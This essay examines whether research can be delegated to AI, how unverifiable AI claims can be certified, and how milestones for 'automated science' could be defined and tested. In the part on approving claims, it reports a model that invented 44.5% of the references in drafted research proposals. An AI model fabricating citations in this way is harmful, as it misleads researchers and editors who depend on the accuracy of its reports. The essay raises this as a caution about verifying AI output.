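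They derive two conditions for giving a research task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

This argument would hold even if the remedy thesis were correct. A machine that needed no critics could produce sound claims alone, but people would still have to take them up. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that research should remain human-led, but the argument does not quite show this, because a machine might do the research and then teach it so well that people could explain and dispute every step. Their best reason for keeping people in the research itself is that skills need practice. They cite an experiment in which people who learned a programming library with AI help did not save much time, and later understood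 the library less well and were worse at finding errors. That is a good reason to train new researchers partly without AI, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, but a weaker reason to limit what experienced researchers delegate.

Heidari and Mohseni consider five objections. The most pressing is that insisting on understanding could lead to deaths if AI would find a cure sooner without it. They reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. The finding would enter the scientific record as "verified", and become "understood" once people could explain and defend it. This answers most of the objection, because patients don't have to wait for an explanation before they get the treatment. They admit that money spent explaining one treatment is not available for finding the next. In emergencies they would let researchers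 put off understanding altogether, but only after a democratic decision, which could take longer than the emergency allows.

Another objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that their understanding would count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that it would still not be human understanding, which is true by definition. They also make the more substantial argument that a society does not really govern itself if it cannot explain or contest the claims it acts on. This is persuasive for claims about safe doses of radiation, but much less so for claims about the excited states of a nucleus, where they would have to rely on their other claim, that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

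According to Heidari and Mohseni, letting an AI with perfect knowledge of human values choose the research questions would be like cancelling an election because a computer can predict the winner. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to current practice, since funders and scientists already choose most questions without consulting the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni accept this point and want those people to have more say.

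Another objection is that researchers lose understanding all the time, since few could work out by hand what their statistical software calculates. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this understanding usually passed to somebody else, such as the software's programmers, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. The amount of understanding lost therefore depends on the laboratory. A laboratory that keeps a statistician who can redo the AI model's analysis has lost little more than one that buys ordinary software.

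Their paper is the work of a mixed community. They disclose that Claude identified four of the main objections, suggested the wording of the central definition, and drafted the reply about AI as a member from points Heidari supplied. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the text without Claude's help.

### Approving what nobody can assess

The remaining objection is that scientists have always accepted claims they could not assess, as Hardwig did with relativity. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people defer to a human expert, somebody in the community still understands the claim and has to answer questions about it. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) similarly describes science as a network in which everyone relies on fallible work. No single check has to be perfect, because a later one may catch what it missed.

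Suppose an AI system sends an editor 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and she approves them all without being able to understand any. Of the claims she approves, 5% are false, the same share as before her review. If she rejected 100 at random, the expected share would still be 5%. If she could recognise half of the false claims and rejected only those, the share would fall to about 2.6%. Her approval would count as evidence by Goldman's test only in this last case.

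A geologist who defers to a virologist adds no evidence of her own, but other virologists have examined the claim and could have objected. The editor's approval is different because neither she nor anyone else has assessed the claims, though readers may assume that she has.

People can certify a claim they don't understand if they can check its source, as the Riemann hypothesis showed. Without such a check, the editor's signature only identifies who is to blame if a claim is false. She could check the system by having laboratories test a random sample of its claims. If about 95% held up, she would have grounds for approving the rest for many uses, though she would not know which were false.

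She would need the test because a claim's presentation is a poor guide to its quality. Kubsch warns that a model's fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is right. He cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, which found that the model had invented 44.5% of the references.

Testing a source also takes people who can run the experiments, and AI may be reducing their number. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of project that use AI. But if laboratories stop training juniors because a model does their work, the next generation could inherit many approved claims and too few people able to test the system that produced them.

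Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain a result found by AI, and whether their arguments depend on results that nobody can explain. They also want human reviewers to report what they cannot follow rather than accept it because the prose is fluent. A reader could then tell whether a reviewer had understood a claim or had only confirmed that it passed a test.

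## What "automated science" would have to include

A forecast that AI will automate science by a certain year needs a way to tell when that has happened. People already use "automated science" to mean very different things. Carnegie Mellon University uses it for systems that choose which experiments to run. The company Sakana claimed much more for its AI Scientist, which came up with ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them for about $15 each. The Bullshit Machines, an online course on language models, calls that claim hype.

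### Four milestones

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) proposed a milestone called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Karnofsky expects some of these systems to check the work of others. One might judge whether a paper is original and another whether it contains errors. He suggests training the judge of originality on how later papers cite earlier ones, so its standard would come partly from what human scientists had accepted. He doesn't say who would declare that PASTA had arrived.

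In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set the goal of building AI systems that make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The systems would generate huge numbers of hypotheses, test them with laboratory robots and publish their reasoning. Kitano calls the prize a symbolic target, and would consider the challenge practically achieved once somebody had to warn the Nobel committee that it might be confused about a recipient's identity.

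A Nobel Prize can come many years after the discovery, as two of Kitano's examples show. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka published a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, and he won in 2012. The chemists who reported in 1977 that a plastic could conduct electricity won in 2000. With similar delays, a machine that won in 2050 might have made its discovery in 2044 or as early as 2027.

OpenAI has reworded its target. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported a plan for a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher". In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision". The company gives no test for meeting this target. It says it has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction,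 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI based that announcement on its own measurements. It used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable for tracking engineering progress, but it removes the cases where people might disagree about whether the work was good. OpenAI's staff still judge which results to pursue.

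Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which broke such work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work by August 2026. At that level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work had reached level 5, where a system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without help.

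The index describes who does the work, so even a score of 100% at level 5 would not show how good the work was. Anthropic compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.

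Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's claims. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR criticised for its sample size and question framing.

| Milestone | Producing results | Checking them | Having them accepted | Who decides |
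|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Yes | Yes | Only where progress depends on it | Nobody in particular |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | Yes | Yes, by experiment | Yes, if the prize is more than a symbol | In effect, the Nobel committee |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Yes | Not stated | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's index at level 5 | Yes | Yes, within the company | No | Anthropic, with outside evaluators planned |

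### The ambiguity in a date

If certification is part of science, a system that only produces results has automated only part of science, however good the results are. "Automated science by 2035" could then mean that by 2035 machines will produce results as good as scientists' results, that they will also check those results without human help, or that scientists will treat them as established. These could happen decades apart. If a machine had written Mendel's paper, someone could date the automation of genetics to 1866, when the paper was published, or to 1900, when scientists began to accept its results.

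Comparing two forecasters' dates therefore doesn't show whether they expect the same events, even if both say 2035. The objection holds even if the remedy thesis is true, because other people could take years to believe a perfect reasoner.

Forecasters have three good replies, and how well each works depends on the kind of claim. At one extreme, a product can test the claim quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Claude designing proteins to bind to chosen targets, and a laboratory can measure whether each one binds. Working on one target at a time, Claude Mythos Preview had an overall hit rate of 35.1%. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical of such projects.

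At the other extreme, suppose an AI system claims that a drug taken from age fifty halves the risk of dementia at eighty. Testing this directly would take thirty years. Until then, a trial could show that the drug lowers the level of some protein in the blood, but neurologists could dispute whether lowering it prevents dementia.

### Effects instead of agreement

One reply is that forecasters care about technology's effects on the world, which require results that work but not agreement about them. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* takes this approach. It names levels, such as "3x AI R&D labor AIs", for how much they would accelerate the labour of AI research.

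This is convincing for the proteins. At Anthropic's hit rate, a chemist would need about three designs to get one that binds, compared with seven to ten at the typical rate. She benefits even if her colleagues think language models understand nothing about biology. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, but she can test the others too.

The dementia drug's effect depends on agreement. Regulators have to approve the drug and doctors have to prescribe it before it can prevent anything, and they will do so early only if they accept the indirect evidence. Suppose the research takes ten years, and waiting for results and arguing about them takes thirty. AI that does the research ten times faster shortens the total from forty years to thirty-one, making the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast. For a protein that takes ten weeks to design and one week to test, the same improvement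 shortens the total from eleven weeks to two.

In a later post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky raised a general version of this problem by asking what would follow if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. Checking can easily be part of the remaining 1%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

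PASTA meets the objection by including every activity that progress needs. If persuading a regulator is one of them, PASTA must either do that or make it unnecessary. In that case, a forecaster who gives a date for PASTA needs a view about regulators as well as AI, but many arguments about the date concern only what machines will be able to do.

### A population as the automated system

Forecasters can also reply that the automated system need not be a single reasoner. Karnofsky allows for "a collection of systems", and Kitano expects many instances of his AI Scientist to specialise and exchange discoveries. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". The members of such a population could criticise and replicate each other's work, as Research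 City's agents try to do.

This answers the objection that AI cannot do science because science requires a community. For the proteins, the population could include agents that operate laboratory robots and repeat one another's measurements. Their agreement would add little to a clear measurement, but they could do all of the work.

A thousand agents could also find flaws in the dementia trial that its designers had missed. But they would still have to wait for the patients to age, and they might agree that lowering the protein prevents dementia only because they had all learned from the same literature. Doctors would also have to decide whether to believe the agents, so a forecaster still has to specify whose acceptance counts.

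### Use in place of consensus

The third reply is that people certify many things by using them. Kitano mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Nobody had met him, but people took his work seriously because they could run the software and see what it did. AI companies can treat research results similarly. OpenAI describes researchers adding successful ideas to the training of its main models, and if a model improves, nobody needs to referee the idea.

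The protein passes this test too, because chemists who find that it binds will keep using it. But use could mislead people about the dementia drug for decades, because patients who take it at fifty and feel well at sixty would probably have felt well anyway. The temporary success of acid-reducing drugs similarly misled doctors about ulcers. Use is good evidence only about what users can observe, and only for the period in which they have observed it.

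All three replies work well for the proteins and poorly for the dementia drug. A predicted date for "automated science" might therefore be reasonable for research like the protein work but far too early for research like the drug work.

### Who grades the researcher

Much of AI research consists of deciding which question to ask and what would answer it, although the field looks like the first kind because a new training method either improves a model or doesn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make these decisions, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors then graded the agent's attempt as if reviewing for a major conference.

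They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was designed for. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and separate credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results with code to reproduce them. The authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet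 Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

Reviewers disagreed about whether the agents had done publishable research. An automated reviewer from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted one, but it usually returned "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdict. A company that used the Stanford tool to decide whether it had met a milestone might have announced success.

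The authors seem the best judges of the three, because they had spent months on the same questions and gave reasons that others can check. Readers can see without trusting Nguyen that a few failed attempts don't prove something impossible. But the authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. A second run of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Still, two research questions are a small sample, and no human team tried to answer them in six days.

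Blind peer review would not remove the need for judgement. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and reporting only those accepted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has about an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

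### One milestone rewritten as two

"An automated AI researcher by March 2028" would be easier to resolve as two statements:

1. By 31 March 2028, an AI system answers at least 10 of 20 unpublished questions in machine learning, each within a week, on a fixed budget and without human help. Outside researchers choose the questions and write a test for each in advance, which the system does not see.
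2. By 31 March 2031, human researchers with no ties to the developer have relied on the main claims of at least five of the resulting 20 papers in their own published work. In a survey of a random sample of specialists, most say that they would rely on each of those five claims without repeating the work.

For the tables project, the hidden test might be whether the system's detector beats the best published one on real datasets that the system has never seen. An organisation independent of the developer would run the test and the survey, and would count all 20 papers so that nobody could report only the best. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others.

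The first statement could come true without the second if a detector won by a trivial margin or if specialists ignored a useful detector. The second could come true without the first if researchers came to rely on five papers but the system had passed fewer than ten tests.

Both statements still require judgement, because somebody has to choose questions that matter and write tests that measure the right thing. The first also leaves out questions that nobody can write a test for in advance, which may include the one about personas. For the dementia drug, the second statement would need a much later date, and even then the specialists could be wrong.
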